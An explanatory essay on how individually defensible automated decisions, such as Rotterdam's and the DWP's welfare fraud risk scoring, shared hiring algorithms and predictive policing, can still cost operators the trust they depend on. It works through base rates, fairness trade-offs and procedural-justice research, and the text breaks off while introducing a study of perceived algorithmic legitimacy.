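# When individually correct AI decisions cost a system the trust it depends on

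## What is a locally correct decision, and what kind of trust does a system need?

Governments and companies use automated systems to help decide whose tax return to audit, whose benefit claim to check, where to send police patrols and which posts to take down. Some of these systems apply written rules, while others learn from past cases which new ones look suspicious. The people a system makes decisions about are its decision subjects, and the body that runs it is its operator. A decision is locally correct if the operator can defend it without reference to the system's other decisions. Decision subjects sometimes come to resent, avoid or campaign against a system even though each of its decisions is locally correct. This matters to the operator because most such systems depend on decision subjects' cooperation.

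Pepita Ceelie, who has a chronic illness, receives welfare in Hoek van Holland, part of Rotterdam. In 2021 the city's risk-scoring algorithm selected her for a fraud investigation. She had to explain why her brother had sent her €150 for her sixtieth birthday. The investigators took more than five months to close the case and found no wrongdoing. Her story comes from the Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), an investigation by WIRED and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The reporters reconstructed the scoring system and let her enter her own details. Her score started at 0.3483, that of an average person, on a scale where 1 is the highest risk. Twenty years at one address lowered it, while being a woman, having a grown-up son and having divorced all raised it. Her final score was 0.643, which counted as high risk.

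Rotterdam could defend the choice, although its statistical reasons were weak. The algorithm had learned from 12,707 earlier investigations, and it only suggested whom to investigate. According to the Municipality of Rotterdam's *Reexamining benefit recipients*, the city's entry in a Dutch register of algorithms, an employee always did the research needed to determine whether a payment was legal, and followed the same process regardless of how the city had selected the person. But Lighthouse Reports obtained internal documents in which the city rated the model only 50 percent more accurate than picking people at random. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, shown the model's performance curve, called it "essentially random guessing".

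### Three senses of "correct"

Whether the city was right to investigate Ceelie depends on what makes a decision correct. A decision may be correct because it is true of the person, as when the system marks a claim as overpaid and the claim is overpaid. It may be correct because it follows the governing law or policy and the procedure the law requires. Or it may be correct because it is the best guess from the available information, as when a doctor rightly orders a scan that comes back clear. The flag on Ceelie was false as an accusation, but it was defensible, if only just, as a guess about where to look.

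A decision can follow a rule correctly and still be wrong about the person it concerns. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, describes an automated assessment of whether sick people qualified for a state-provided caregiver. One field asked about foot problems, and an assessor recorded none because the person was an amputee. The answer fitted the question, but the software then worked from a record that left out the amputation, which was why the person needed help. The same chapter imagines a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. The coach applies this rule with perfect consistency, but it is useless for predicting who will run fast.

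A flag can also be correct and still break the rule. The Dutch government used a system named SyRI to identify citizens likely to commit welfare or tax fraud, and some of those it flagged may well have been committing it. A Dutch court nonetheless found the system unlawful in February 2020, for reasons that greater accuracy would not have fixed. According to JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), SyRI breached the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights because the government had not disclosed its risk models and nobody could verify them.

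The best-guess test is the easiest one to claim a decision has passed, but it is the hardest to actually meet because "best" implies a comparison with other methods. Rotterdam's Court of Audit criticised the city for never evaluating whether its algorithms did better than the human methods they replaced.

### Flags, base rates and precision

A flag is a system output that singles out a person, place or post for a check or a sanction. The check itself can be a burden. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to score requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes or out of work. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), if a request scores above a threshold, the department pauses the payment and refers the request to a caseworker, who decides whether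 to pay without knowing that the model produced the referral. A legitimate claimant gets the money, but first has to find and supply extra evidence. The median delay is one day.

A false flag is a flag on someone who turns out to have done nothing wrong. Precision is the share of flagged cases that turn out to be real. The number of false flags a system produces depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of the whole population that has what the operator is looking for. At the Department for Work and Pensions, a specialist team checks a sample of claims to estimate base rates. In the department's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), 24 in 100 Universal Credit claims were incorrect, as were 18 in 100 claims for Housing Benefit, which helps people pay rent.

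Housing Benefit shows how the two figures fit together. DWP also scores these claims for risk, and official figures in The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) show that two-thirds of those it flagged as potentially high risk over three years were legitimate. Precision was therefore about one in three, whereas the pilot had suggested two in three, according to *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) by Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that obtained the data. About 18 in 100 randomly chosen claims are incorrect, compared with about 33 in 100 flagged claims. These figures come from different years, so the comparison is rough, but the tool seems to have done much better than chance even though most of the people it flagged had a correct claim. An operator can therefore be right to call it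 effective while a claimant is also right that it mostly bothers honest people.

The rarer wrongdoing is, the larger the share of flags that fall on honest people. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, equals the base rate multiplied by the system's improvement over random selection. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) puts that improvement at 2.9 for its advances model. If 5 in 100 requests were fraudulent, precision would be 14.5 percent, and about 85 of every 100 flags would fall on honest people. The department argues that the alternatives, doing nothing about fraud or demanding evidence from everybody, are worse. If that is right, each flag is a reasonable decision, even when it falls on an honest person.

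These figures need careful reading because an incorrect claim does not mean the claimant was dishonest. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) sorts incorrect payments into fraud, claimant error and official error, which is the government's own mistake. Its *Background information and methodology note* (2026) warns that the estimates do not measure proven fraud. For Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, DWP counted £1.03 billion in overpayments to people it would not reasonably expect to know they had a change to report. Flagging one of those claims would raise the system's precision even though the claimant was blameless.

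The hit rate also depends on which errors are counted. The National Audit Office found that DWP's targeted reviews of Universal Credit claims turned up errors in 20 percent of cases in 2024-25, compared with 24 percent in a random sample. Targeting therefore seems to do worse than chance, but DWP says the reviews target large errors, while the random sample includes any error above 10p.

### Trust, compliance and legitimacy

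The word "trust" covers several attitudes, and people can hold some of them toward a system without the others. Trust proper is the expectation that a system and the people behind it will act rightly where one cannot check. Acceptance is going along with a decision for any reason, such as finding it fair or lacking the strength to appeal. Compliance is doing what the rule requires, whatever the motive. Another Rotterdam claimant, whom the reporters call Imane, complied. A few weeks after surgery, she went to the library to print months of bank statements. Investigators told her they were the wrong ones and suspended her benefits, and two days later she sent the right ones. But she would not let the reporters use her real name because she feared what city officials might do.

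Legitimacy concerns the power behind the decision. Perceived legitimacy is the belief among those subject to a power that it is rightfully held and used. Normative legitimacy is whether it is rightfully held and used, whatever people believe. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes the two as descriptive and prescriptive concepts. His example of the prescriptive kind is German constitutional law, under which any interference with freedom or property needs an explicit basis in statute. A fraud check without that basis would fail the test even if every claimant were content with it. The reverse also happens, when nobody believes that a lawful and careful authority is legitimate.

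The study of legitimacy as belief goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, who distinguished traditional, charismatic and rational grounds for it. Engel interprets the rational ground as government that solves real social problems, while Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, takes Weber to mean that people believe in the propriety of institutions bound by rules. On Engel's reading, an automated fraud detector would earn legitimacy by catching fraud, but on Abiri's, people would also have to see that it was bound by rules.

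Abiri takes his definition of legitimacy from the political theorist David Beetham. On this view, recognition depends on whether power appears to be bound by rules, justified, and held by institutions that represent the people it governs. He separates this from alignment, the technical work of making an AI system pursue the right objectives safely, and argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a full-blown legitimacy crisis. Whether such recognition amounts to real legitimacy is disputed.

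Abiri and Engel both rely on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler for the link from belief to behaviour. Tyler found that people comply because they regard authorities and procedures as proper, and not only because the outcomes benefit them. According to Engel, the most important source of compliance with almost any legal rule is how people feel officials and courts have treated them or someone close to them.

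Behaviour alone rarely reveals the attitude behind it. Engel describes a laboratory experiment in which participants earned money at a tedious task and owed 30 percent of it in tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. They could pay for more say over which organisations received it. Those with more influence paid their tax more faithfully, which looks like respect for a fair procedure. But most of them also believed, correctly, that they would find the other participants' choices of recipient acceptable. Engel and his colleagues concluded that people had wanted a say mainly so that they could send the money where they wished.

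### What a system needs from the people it decides about

No operator needs its decision subjects to like the system or to agree with every decision. It needs enough perceived legitimacy that they go on doing things it cannot cheaply compel or verify:

- giving truthful information about themselves;
- reporting what they see to the operator;
- following the rules when nobody is checking;
- applying for what they are entitled to, when they could stay away;
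- granting political permission, through voters, legislators and courts, for the system to run at all.

A welfare system depends most on claimants giving truthful information. The Department for Work and Pensions estimates that undeclared earnings, partners and savings accounted for more than £6 of every £10 it overpaid on Universal Credit because of fraud. Claimants know these facts about themselves, and the department mostly does not. The estimate is evidence of that dependence, but not that distrust makes people hide things, since plenty of people would hide savings from an agency they thought perfectly fair. The system depends next on people's willingness to apply, which is harder to see because those who are entitled to help but don't apply never appear in a sample of claims.

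Policing depends most on people reporting crime. Predictive systems send patrols to places where past records suggest that crime is likely, and many of those records begin with a call from a victim or a witness. If a neighbourhood stops calling, the police lose both the cases and the data. Moderation depends most on voluntary rule-following, because a platform can manage its volume of posts only if most users keep to the rules, though it also wants users to report what its filters miss. Unlike most benefit claimants, platform users can leave, and Abiri lists audience withdrawal among the prospects that platforms faced once the public began to question their right to set the rules.

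Political permission matters in all three fields, and an operator can lose it suddenly, as the Dutch government did with SyRI. In Britain, a plan to make banks monitor accounts for benefit fraud failed to pass Parliament in 2024, and the government had to reintroduce a bank-data power in a new bill in January 2025. Better engineering does not always win permission. When Amsterdam tried to build a fairer fraud-prevention algorithm, Smart Check, one critic argued that no technical change could remove the risk to welfare recipients' rights, according to an account published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

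### Why the scandals are weak evidence

Most of the cases that made automated decisions notorious involved wrong decisions. Dutch authorities wrongly accused more than 20,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. Some families lost their homes, and the government resigned in January 2021. Lighthouse Reports notes that it remains unclear how large a part machine learning played in choosing those families. British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud based on data from faulty software. SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, was unlawful. These failures are enough to explain the public anger, so none of the cases alone can show that correct decisions erode trust.

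Some of the scholarship has the same weakness. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) argue that agencies hold their power because people have faith in their expertise, and that automation gives that expertise away. This argument would hold even if every output were right, but the legal challenges they cite concern outcomes they call bizarre and unintelligible. Abiri offers social media as a case where performance rose while legitimacy fell. But by performance he means wider access and easier speech, so the case is weak evidence about whether platforms judged individual posts correctly.

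Individual stories are just as hard to sort. Ceelie is angry about two investigations, but the first took place in 2015, two years before Rotterdam began to use the algorithm. Another claimant, Oran, fought the city in court for three years before he cleared his name and recovered €6,000. When he saw his risk scores, he bitterly dismissed them as "just a bunch of numbers", although his files showed that he had been selected as one of a batch of single men, not by the algorithm. His reaction suggests that people can resent being scored even when the score leads to nothing, but he had also just spent years under a false accusation.

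Systems also flag many honest people, like Ceelie, on a reasonable guess. If a decision is correct only when it matches the truth, their grievance is one more harm from error. But if the best available guess counts as correct, they are the main evidence that correct decisions can do damage. A cleaner test would follow people whom a system had flagged accurately and lawfully, along with similar people it had left alone, to see which group was more likely to keep declaring, reporting and applying.

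## How can defensible decisions add up to a shared grievance?

An operator can give each honest person it flags a reason, as Rotterdam barely could with Pepita Ceelie. But people also compare their treatment with their neighbours', and flags may be spread very unevenly across a population even when the operator can defend each one. An invented case shows how this can happen.

### A worked example

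Suppose a welfare office pays 10,000 claimants, 300 of whom have incorrect claims. Group A is 2,000 people in a district where many jobs have irregular hours. Their incomes change often, so they have more to report and make more mistakes, and 200 of them have incorrect claims. Group B is the other 8,000 claimants, 100 of whom have incorrect claims. Each year a model flags 1,000 people for a check. In this example, "honest" means only that a person's claim is correct.

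| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Incorrect claims (base rate) | 200 (10%) | 100 (1.25%) | 300 (3%) |
| People flagged | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Incorrect claims found | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Precision | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| False flags | 560 | 240 | 800 |
| Honest people | 1,800 | 7,900 | 9,700 |
| Share of honest people flagged | 31% | 3% | 8% |
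| Share of incorrect claims missed | 30% | 40% | 33% |

Random checks would find an incorrect claim 3 percent of the time, while checks on flagged people find one 20 percent of the time. This example assumes that every flagged person has the same 20 percent risk. If a woman in group A asks why the office picked her, it can truthfully answer that it had as much reason to check her as anyone it flagged in group B.

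Yet an honest person in group A is about ten times as likely to be flagged as an honest person in group B. At 20 percent precision, there are four false flags for every incorrect claim the model finds. The 140 incorrect claims found in group A therefore come with 560 false flags among only 1,800 honest people, while the 60 found in group B come with 240 among 7,900. Nobody at the office needs to dislike group A for this to happen, and the model doesn't need data on group membership, since data on irregular earnings would be enough.

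### Why the fairness measures conflict

The office might hope to close this gap while keeping its flags equally reliable in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why it cannot do so without giving something else up. She derived an equation that links the share of honest people flagged to the base rate *b*, the precision, and the miss rate, which is the share of incorrect claims the model fails to flag:

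false-flag rate = *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

This gives 200/1,800 × 4 × 0.7, or 31 percent, for group A and 100/7,900 × 4 × 0.6, or 3 percent, for group B. If the two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate, only the base rate can differ, so groups with unequal base rates must have unequal false-flag rates. The exception is perfect prediction, where the middle term is zero and no honest person is flagged.

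The office could still equalise precision and false-flag rates if it accepted very unequal miss rates. To lower group A's false-flag rate to 3 percent, it would have to find only 14 of the group's 200 incorrect claims, or 7 percent instead of 70, while finding 60 percent of those in group B. It could not raise group B's false-flag rate to 31 percent instead, because even finding all 100 of that group's incorrect claims at 20 percent precision would produce only 400 false flags, or 5 percent of the group's honest people.

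If the office gave up equal precision, the complaint would come from group B instead. Suppose it found the same 200 incorrect claims and flagged the same 800 honest people, but with the same false-flag rate and the same miss rate in both groups. Precision would be about 47 percent in group A and 9 percent in group B. A flagged person in group B would then be slightly less likely to have an incorrect claim than a randomly chosen person in group A.

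In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for systems that give a probability instead of a yes or no. They set three conditions. The scores must be calibrated, so that among people with a score of 20 percent, about 20 percent in each group have the predicted trait. People with the trait must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people without it. A system can meet all three conditions only if its predictions are perfect or the trait is equally common in both groups, and it can come close to meeting them only if one of those is nearly true. The proof applies to human caseworkers as much as to software.

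Both proofs followed a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the Florida data, the reoffending rate was 51 percent for black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, though such rates depend on police records, which can reflect where officers looked for crime. Chouldechova concluded that the gap in errors followed directly from equal reliability and unequal reoffending rates.

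In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose relaxing calibration to a weaker, related condition that is compatible with equal error rates. An operator that wants full calibration still has to choose between it and equal error rates. Amsterdam had to choose between fairness measures when it built Smart Check.

### Repeated flags

The invented office runs its model every year. If flags are independent from year to year, about 84 percent of honest people in group A will have been falsely flagged at least once after five years, compared with 14 percent in group B.

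But independent draws are unrealistic, because a model that relies on stable traits will keep flagging the same people. Being a woman and having divorced both raised Ceelie's score, and neither was likely to change. If the office flags the same people every year, the share of honest people ever flagged stays at 31 percent in group A and 3 percent in group B. But 560 people in group A then go through five checks that find nothing, compared with only about five people if the draws were independent.

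The office issues 4,000 false flags over the five years in either case. Fewer people have a complaint under fixed draws than under independent ones, but their complaints are severe rather than mild. Real systems probably fall in between. An operator could reduce repeated false flags by lowering a person's score after a check that finds nothing.

### One model, many institutions

People can also meet the same judgment at one institution after another. Kyle Behm was rejected for job after job, then learned that the firms were all using the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently picked up on his mental health condition. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) retells this story from the writer Cathy O'Neil. Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture. They fear it will lead to outcome homogenization, in which the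 same people get bad outcomes everywhere. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) found on standard test datasets that sharing training data reliably made outcomes more homogeneous, and that the effect was generally stronger for individuals than for groups.

Institutions can end up using the same algorithm because each one chooses well. In a model from *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), two firms take turns to hire one candidate each. Each firm does better by switching from its own algorithm to a more accurate shared one, whatever the other firm does. Yet when both switch, the average quality of their hires can fall, because two independent judgments contain more information than one judgment used twice.

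The largest real-world evidence comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records of 3.4 million people who applied for jobs at 156 employers. All the employers screened applicants through the vendor pymetrics, whose models scored how applicants played online games. Of those who applied for four positions, 10 percent got a negative recommendation for all four, and of those who applied for ten, 4 percent got one for all ten. Both figures were higher than expected by chance. The researchers also ran a sample of applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, and every applicant passed at least 52. But applicants would have needed about 25 applications to bring the risk of universal rejection below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the models' results had been independent.

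Universal rejections could exceed chance even if the decisions were correct, since some applicants may have suited few of the jobs they applied for. The researchers did not test whether the games predicted job performance. They compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, where universal rejection was no more common than chance predicts. But the invented applications were designed to be equally appealing, which removed the differences in ability that might lead several employers to reject the same real person. The comparison therefore probably overstates the effect of sharing a vendor.

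Different models can also agree with one another. In a simulation in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and kept the top quarter. If 20 firms judged independently, all of them would reject about 0.3 percent of applicants, but in the simulation they all rejected around 20 percent. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten language models before and after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Post-training made the models better at choosing applicants by skills and experience, but raised the share of applicants whom every model rejected from 5.6 to 17.3 percent. That share ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 percent across demographic groups, mainly because of bias against older applicants, so some of these rejections were not defensible.

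Hedden and Raghavan think critics exaggerate the danger of employers sharing an algorithm. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will end up without one however many algorithms the employers use. A shared algorithm might also make discrimination easier to find and remove. But they concede that if firms hire everyone above a fixed score, a shared algorithm leaves more people without any job. Still, they doubt that the same people would lose out year after year, because a decent algorithm responds to new credentials and recent performance. That argument is weaker for fraud scores built on traits such as sex and divorce.

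Flags also differ from job applications because a claimant bears the burden of every flag, whereas an applicant needs only one acceptance. Identical rejections therefore harm applicants far more than varied ones do. Suppose five agencies each flagged 31 percent of the honest people in group A. Five unrelated models would flag 84 percent of them at least once, while one shared model would flag the same 31 percent five times, leaving fewer people with a grievance but giving each of them a worse one.

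### Shared stories and misplaced distrust

A grievance can spread to people who have never been flagged. Suppose an honest claimant in group A has ten honest friends in that group. If flags are independent, there is a 98 percent chance that at least one of those friends is flagged and checked in a given year. The chance is about 27 percent for a claimant in group B with ten honest friends there. Friends are also more likely to hear about checks that found nothing, since people whose claims were wrong have less reason to talk about being checked. If people's willingness to comply depends partly on how officials have treated those close to them, as Engel argues, these stories could affect compliance even among claimants who were never checked themselves.

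Knowles, Richards and colleagues (2022) theorise in *Humble Machines* that people who are distrusted come to distrust in return. They argue that an unfavourable decision implies an accusation, which hurts most when it concerns a person's honesty. People resent having to prove themselves under rules they cannot see. They may also become demoralised, because someone whom nobody trusts has less reason to act in a trustworthy way. People with unusual lives, who are harder for automated systems to classify, may come to feel contempt for AI in general, so that one operator's false flags damage trust in another's systems. The paper presents no new data, and its main examples, a failed welfare automation in Indiana and the British Post Office scandal, involve wrong decisions.

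Misplaced distrust also deprives operators of information. A lender that refuses someone never learns whether that person would have repaid. A welfare office has the opposite problem, because it learns only about the people it checks. Knowles and colleagues also warn that one system's output can become another's input. Landlords and employers look at credit scores, for example, so a mistake in a score can also hurt a person's chances of getting a home or a job. They recommend "humble trust", which means counting the harm to wrongly distrusted people when setting the threshold for a flag. The operator would also sometimes trust randomly chosen people in borderline cases to find out whom the system is misjudging.

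### Does a sound flag wrong an honest person?

Honest people in group A have an understandable complaint, but philosophers disagree about whether anyone has wronged them. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), Brian Hedden argues that unequal false-flag rates do not make a prediction unfair. He imagines giving each person a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, then sending the people at random into two rooms. The best way to predict the flips is to predict heads whenever the labelled chance is above half.

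Suppose a method predicts heads for every coin with more than a 50 percent chance of heads. In one room, 12 people have coins with a 75 percent chance of heads and 8 have coins with a 12.5 percent chance. In another, 10 people have a 60 percent chance and 10 have a 40 percent chance. Each room should produce ten heads, but among people whose coins land tails, the method wrongly predicts heads for 30 percent in the first room and 40 percent in the second. The rates differ because the chances in the second room are closer to 50 percent, not because the method treats anyone worse for being in that room. Robert Long, in *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2021), likewise calls equality of false-positive rates "morally irrelevant".

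Hedden accepts that unequal rates can be evidence of unfairness, and that people can use a fair prediction unfairly. He also admits that his rooms, unlike races, have no history of oppression and do not influence the coins. A reply to him, which its authors summarise for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, argues that his example does not apply to most automated decision systems in use today. Deborah Hellman, in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), objects that equal precision concerns what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how to act. In her view, if the balance between false flags and missed cases differs between groups, that is reason to suspect unfairness but not proof of it.

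Renée Jorgensen's *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* gives the complaint a firmer basis. She interprets the right to be treated as an individual as a right to a fair share of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law. Officials may use statistics, but people must be able to anticipate which facts will count against them and choose to avoid them. By that standard, Ceelie was wronged even if her score was accurate, because she could hardly have guessed that having an adult son would raise it. Dancy's *Beyond Algorithmic Equality* (2026) makes a similar complaint about tools for predicting reoffending, where parental neglect or experience of domestic violence can raise a person's score. In the invented office, people could avoid a flag for late paperwork, but few could easily avoid one for irregular hours.

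Defenders of profiling answer that a check is a small burden and that everyone benefits from the wrongdoing it prevents. In the best-known defence, *Racial Profiling*, Risse and Zeckhauser assume that race is significantly correlated with the propensity to commit certain crimes and that profiling helps to curb crime. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Annabelle Lever replied that if a search is such a small burden, innocent white people should be willing to accept random searches too.

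Under her proposal, a thousand random checks in the worked example would fall on 10 percent of honest people in each group, but they would find about 30 incorrect claims instead of 200. Finding 200 would take nearly 6,700 checks, or two-thirds of all claimants. Airports accept that kind of inefficiency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that every passenger's bag is scanned, even though some passengers pose more risk than others. But a bag scan is quick, while Ceelie's investigation lasted more than five months.

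Jorgensen's account fits group A's complaint better than Hedden's does. Honest people in group A can accept that the office had equal grounds for every flag and still object that they bear most of the burden of finding other people's mistakes. Hedden's argument is compatible with this objection, because he thinks the best remedy may be to keep the prediction and change what officials do with it. For example, the office could make its checks shorter or pay people for their time when a check finds nothing.

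## How do people judge a decision that a machine makes about them?

An honest claimant in group A sees a letter asking for bank statements, and perhaps an official who listens to her or does not, but she never sees the welfare office's figures on precision and false flags. Psychologists who study procedural justice argue that people form much of their opinion of an authority from experiences like these. Procedural justice is the fairness of how an authority reaches a decision and treats the person, as distinct from the fairness of the result. If they are right, an operator can lose support even when its decision is correct, because of how it reached that decision.

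### From fair treatment to compliance

Tyler, Goff and MacCoun (2015), in *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States*, describe four things people want when they deal with the police or the courts. People want a voice, meaning a chance to give their side before the authority decides. They want neutrality, meaning decisions based on the facts and on rules that apply to everyone. They want respect for their dignity and rights. They also want to trust officials' motives, which they judge by whether officials listen and explain themselves. Rotterdam gave Pepita Ceelie a voice, but only after an algorithm had selected her under rules she could not see.

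Tyler and colleagues think treatment matters so much because people take it as a sign of their standing. A police officer represents society, so someone an officer treats with contempt may conclude that society does not see her as a full member. Someone treated with courtesy may expect the authorities to help when she needs them. This would explain how a check can hurt someone even if she loses no money.

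According to the theory, people who think the police act fairly come to see them as legitimate, and are then more willing to obey the law, report crimes and give evidence. In Sunshine and Tyler's survey of New Yorkers, perceived legitimacy explained compliance and cooperation better than risk and reward did. Making a policy fairly also adds to legitimacy, separately from applying it fairly. An operator might therefore lose support by designing a risk model without consulting claimants, even if its caseworkers are always polite.

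A machine affects all four elements. A claimant cannot argue with a risk score. The score has no manners or motives, so she can judge only those of the people who chose to use it. A machine could also seem more neutral than a person, or less. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) note in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* that people might see a program as free of personal bias, but might also see it as discriminatory or feel that it reduces them to data.

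### Does fair treatment cause compliance?

Much of the evidence for this theory comes from surveys that ask people both how the police behave and whether they themselves obey the law. The answers are correlated, but that does not show that better treatment would change anyone's behaviour. People who already distrust the police may experience an ordinary stop as disrespectful, and people who habitually follow rules may think well of those who enforce them.

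In a 2017 essay, Nagin and Telep challenged the claim that fair treatment increases compliance. Tyler replied that experiments and other causal studies from several fields were enough to justify going ahead with reform, according to a summary in *New Developments in Procedural Fairness* (2017). In *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, Nagin and Telep reviewed the studies published since their essay and still saw a lack of evidence that policies improving treatment also make people more law-abiding.

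Experiments show that how police treat people can change what people say about them. *Procedural Justice Training for Police* (Vaughn, Feigenberg and Luben, 2021) describes one in which researchers randomly assigned people to watch a simulated traffic stop with a fair, an unfair or a neutral officer. Those who saw the fair officer expressed more trust, a stronger obligation to obey and more willingness to cooperate. Results from real policing are less consistent. Of three studies that measured outcomes after officers were trained in procedural justice, one found fewer complaints and less use of force, another found fewer arrests, and the third found no clear fall in the use of force.

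In a later trial, *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 120 crime hot spots in three cities to either officers with intensive training or standard practice. The trained officers treated people more fairly and made many fewer arrests, and crime fell by 14 percent relative to the other hot spots. Residents were also less likely to think the police harassed people, but there was no significant difference in how legitimate they thought the police were. Fair treatment may have changed behaviour, but there is no sign in the trial that it did so by raising perceived legitimacy.

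Pooled results also leave it uncertain whether fair treatment by police leads people to see them as legitimate. *Procedural justice and forensic mental health* reports a review of 28 studies of police training. The odds that people reported complying and cooperating were 1.62 times as high when officers had the training. The estimate for perceived legitimacy was almost as large, at 1.58, but too imprecise to rule out no effect. *Reassessing the Relationship Between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy* examined whether fair treatment or belief in legitimacy came first among young offenders, and left it unclear whether police fairness builds that belief.

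Critics also disagree about how widely the theory applies. György Gajduschek, whose paper appears in the same 2017 digest as Tyler's reply, used Hungarian surveys to argue that sanctions are crucial to whether people obey the law, and that the theory may not hold outside the English-speaking world. But *Procedural Justice in Policing* lists supportive studies from China, Israel, Slovenia and South Korea.

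A different objection would stand even if every causal link held. According to *The limits of procedural justice*, reforms that play down the coercive side of police work may obscure the question of when the police should use their power at all. Similarly, courteous letters would not reduce group A's share of the checks.

### Trading speed for wrongful rejections

Welfare agencies often promote automation as a way to pay people sooner. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain how much accuracy they would give up for speed. In the first two surveys, participants compared a public servant with an AI program that was usually faster but wrongly rejected more claims. For example, it might decide a week sooner but make 5 percent more wrongful rejections. Participants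 answered on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). In the third survey, they chose between pairs of AI programs.

About half the participants answered for themselves. The rest had to answer as someone in the other group would, so claimants imagined being non-claimants and vice versa.

| | US, early 2022 | Britain, late 2022 | US, late 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 | 800 |
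| Share who were claimants | 20% | 48% | 50% |
| Choice offered | Human or AI | Human or AI | One AI or another |
| Usual wait with a human | 8 weeks | 4 weeks | 40 working days |
| Extra wrongful rejections accepted | 2.4 points per week saved | 5 points per week saved | 0.2 points per 1% of the wait saved |
| How much less willing claimants were to use AI | 5.9 points out of 100 | 5.7 points out of 100 | Not measured |

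The three exchange rates are nearly the same when the time saved is measured as a share of the wait. A week is an eighth of the wait in the first survey and a quarter in the second, so in each survey people accepted about 0.2 points of extra wrongful rejections for every 1 percent cut from the wait. The researchers had expected British participants to mind 5 extra points of wrongful rejections more than they valued a week saved, but the two roughly balanced.

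In the first two surveys, claimants were on average slightly less willing than non-claimants to use the AI at every combination of speed and accuracy. The third survey suggests that this was not because they feared wrongful rejection more, since claimants gave errors slightly less weight than non-claimants did, and speed only about half as much. Making a program 50 percent more likely to reject people wrongly cut its chance of being chosen by 58 percentage points among claimants and 64 among non-claimants. Making it 50 percent faster raised that chance by 11 points among claimants and 19 among non-claimants. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants fail to recognise. One possibility is the chance to explain oneself to a person, but the surveys did not cover it.

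Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to use AI by 6.4 points in the first survey. They still overestimated it by 4.2 points in the British survey, although the researchers paid them 3p for each answer within 5 points of the claimants' average. The researchers found no credible evidence that knowing a claimant, having claimed other benefits or expecting to claim soon made their estimates more accurate. British claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by only 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. The contrast between the two groups was weaker in the third survey, because claimants misjudged how much non-claimants cared about accuracy.

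An operator could therefore win majority support for a system that claimants dislike, since most voters are not claimants. Well-meaning people who speak for claimants could make the problem worse by misrepresenting what claimants want.

British participants also said how their trust in the government would change if it replaced public servants with each program. The less they wanted a program, the more trust they expected to lose. The correlation was 0.77 for claimants and 0.84 for non-claimants, where 1 would be a perfect match. But people answered both questions about the same imaginary program, one after the other, so their general feeling about it may have shaped both answers. Lost trust was more closely linked to extra wrongful rejections than to slower decisions, so these results are mainly evidence about error.

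The British survey removes that difficulty in one combination, where the AI was exactly as fast and as accurate as a public servant. The average answer was then 45.4, slightly but significantly on the human side of 50. So people can prefer a human even when they believe the machine would make no more mistakes, though the preference was weak.

The researchers told some British participants that a claimant could appeal a wrongful rejection to a public servant. Those participants believed it, but the right of appeal had no significant effect on how they weighed speed against accuracy.

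### Outcomes, reasons and appeals

Appeals did better in a different kind of experiment. Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, gave Americans short invented cases in which a company's program chose adverts or songs, removed videos, screened job applicants or settled insurance claims. Participants used a slider from −100 to +100 to show how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate. The researchers ran nine surveys, each with between 384 and 538 people, to see how each added detail affected the ratings.

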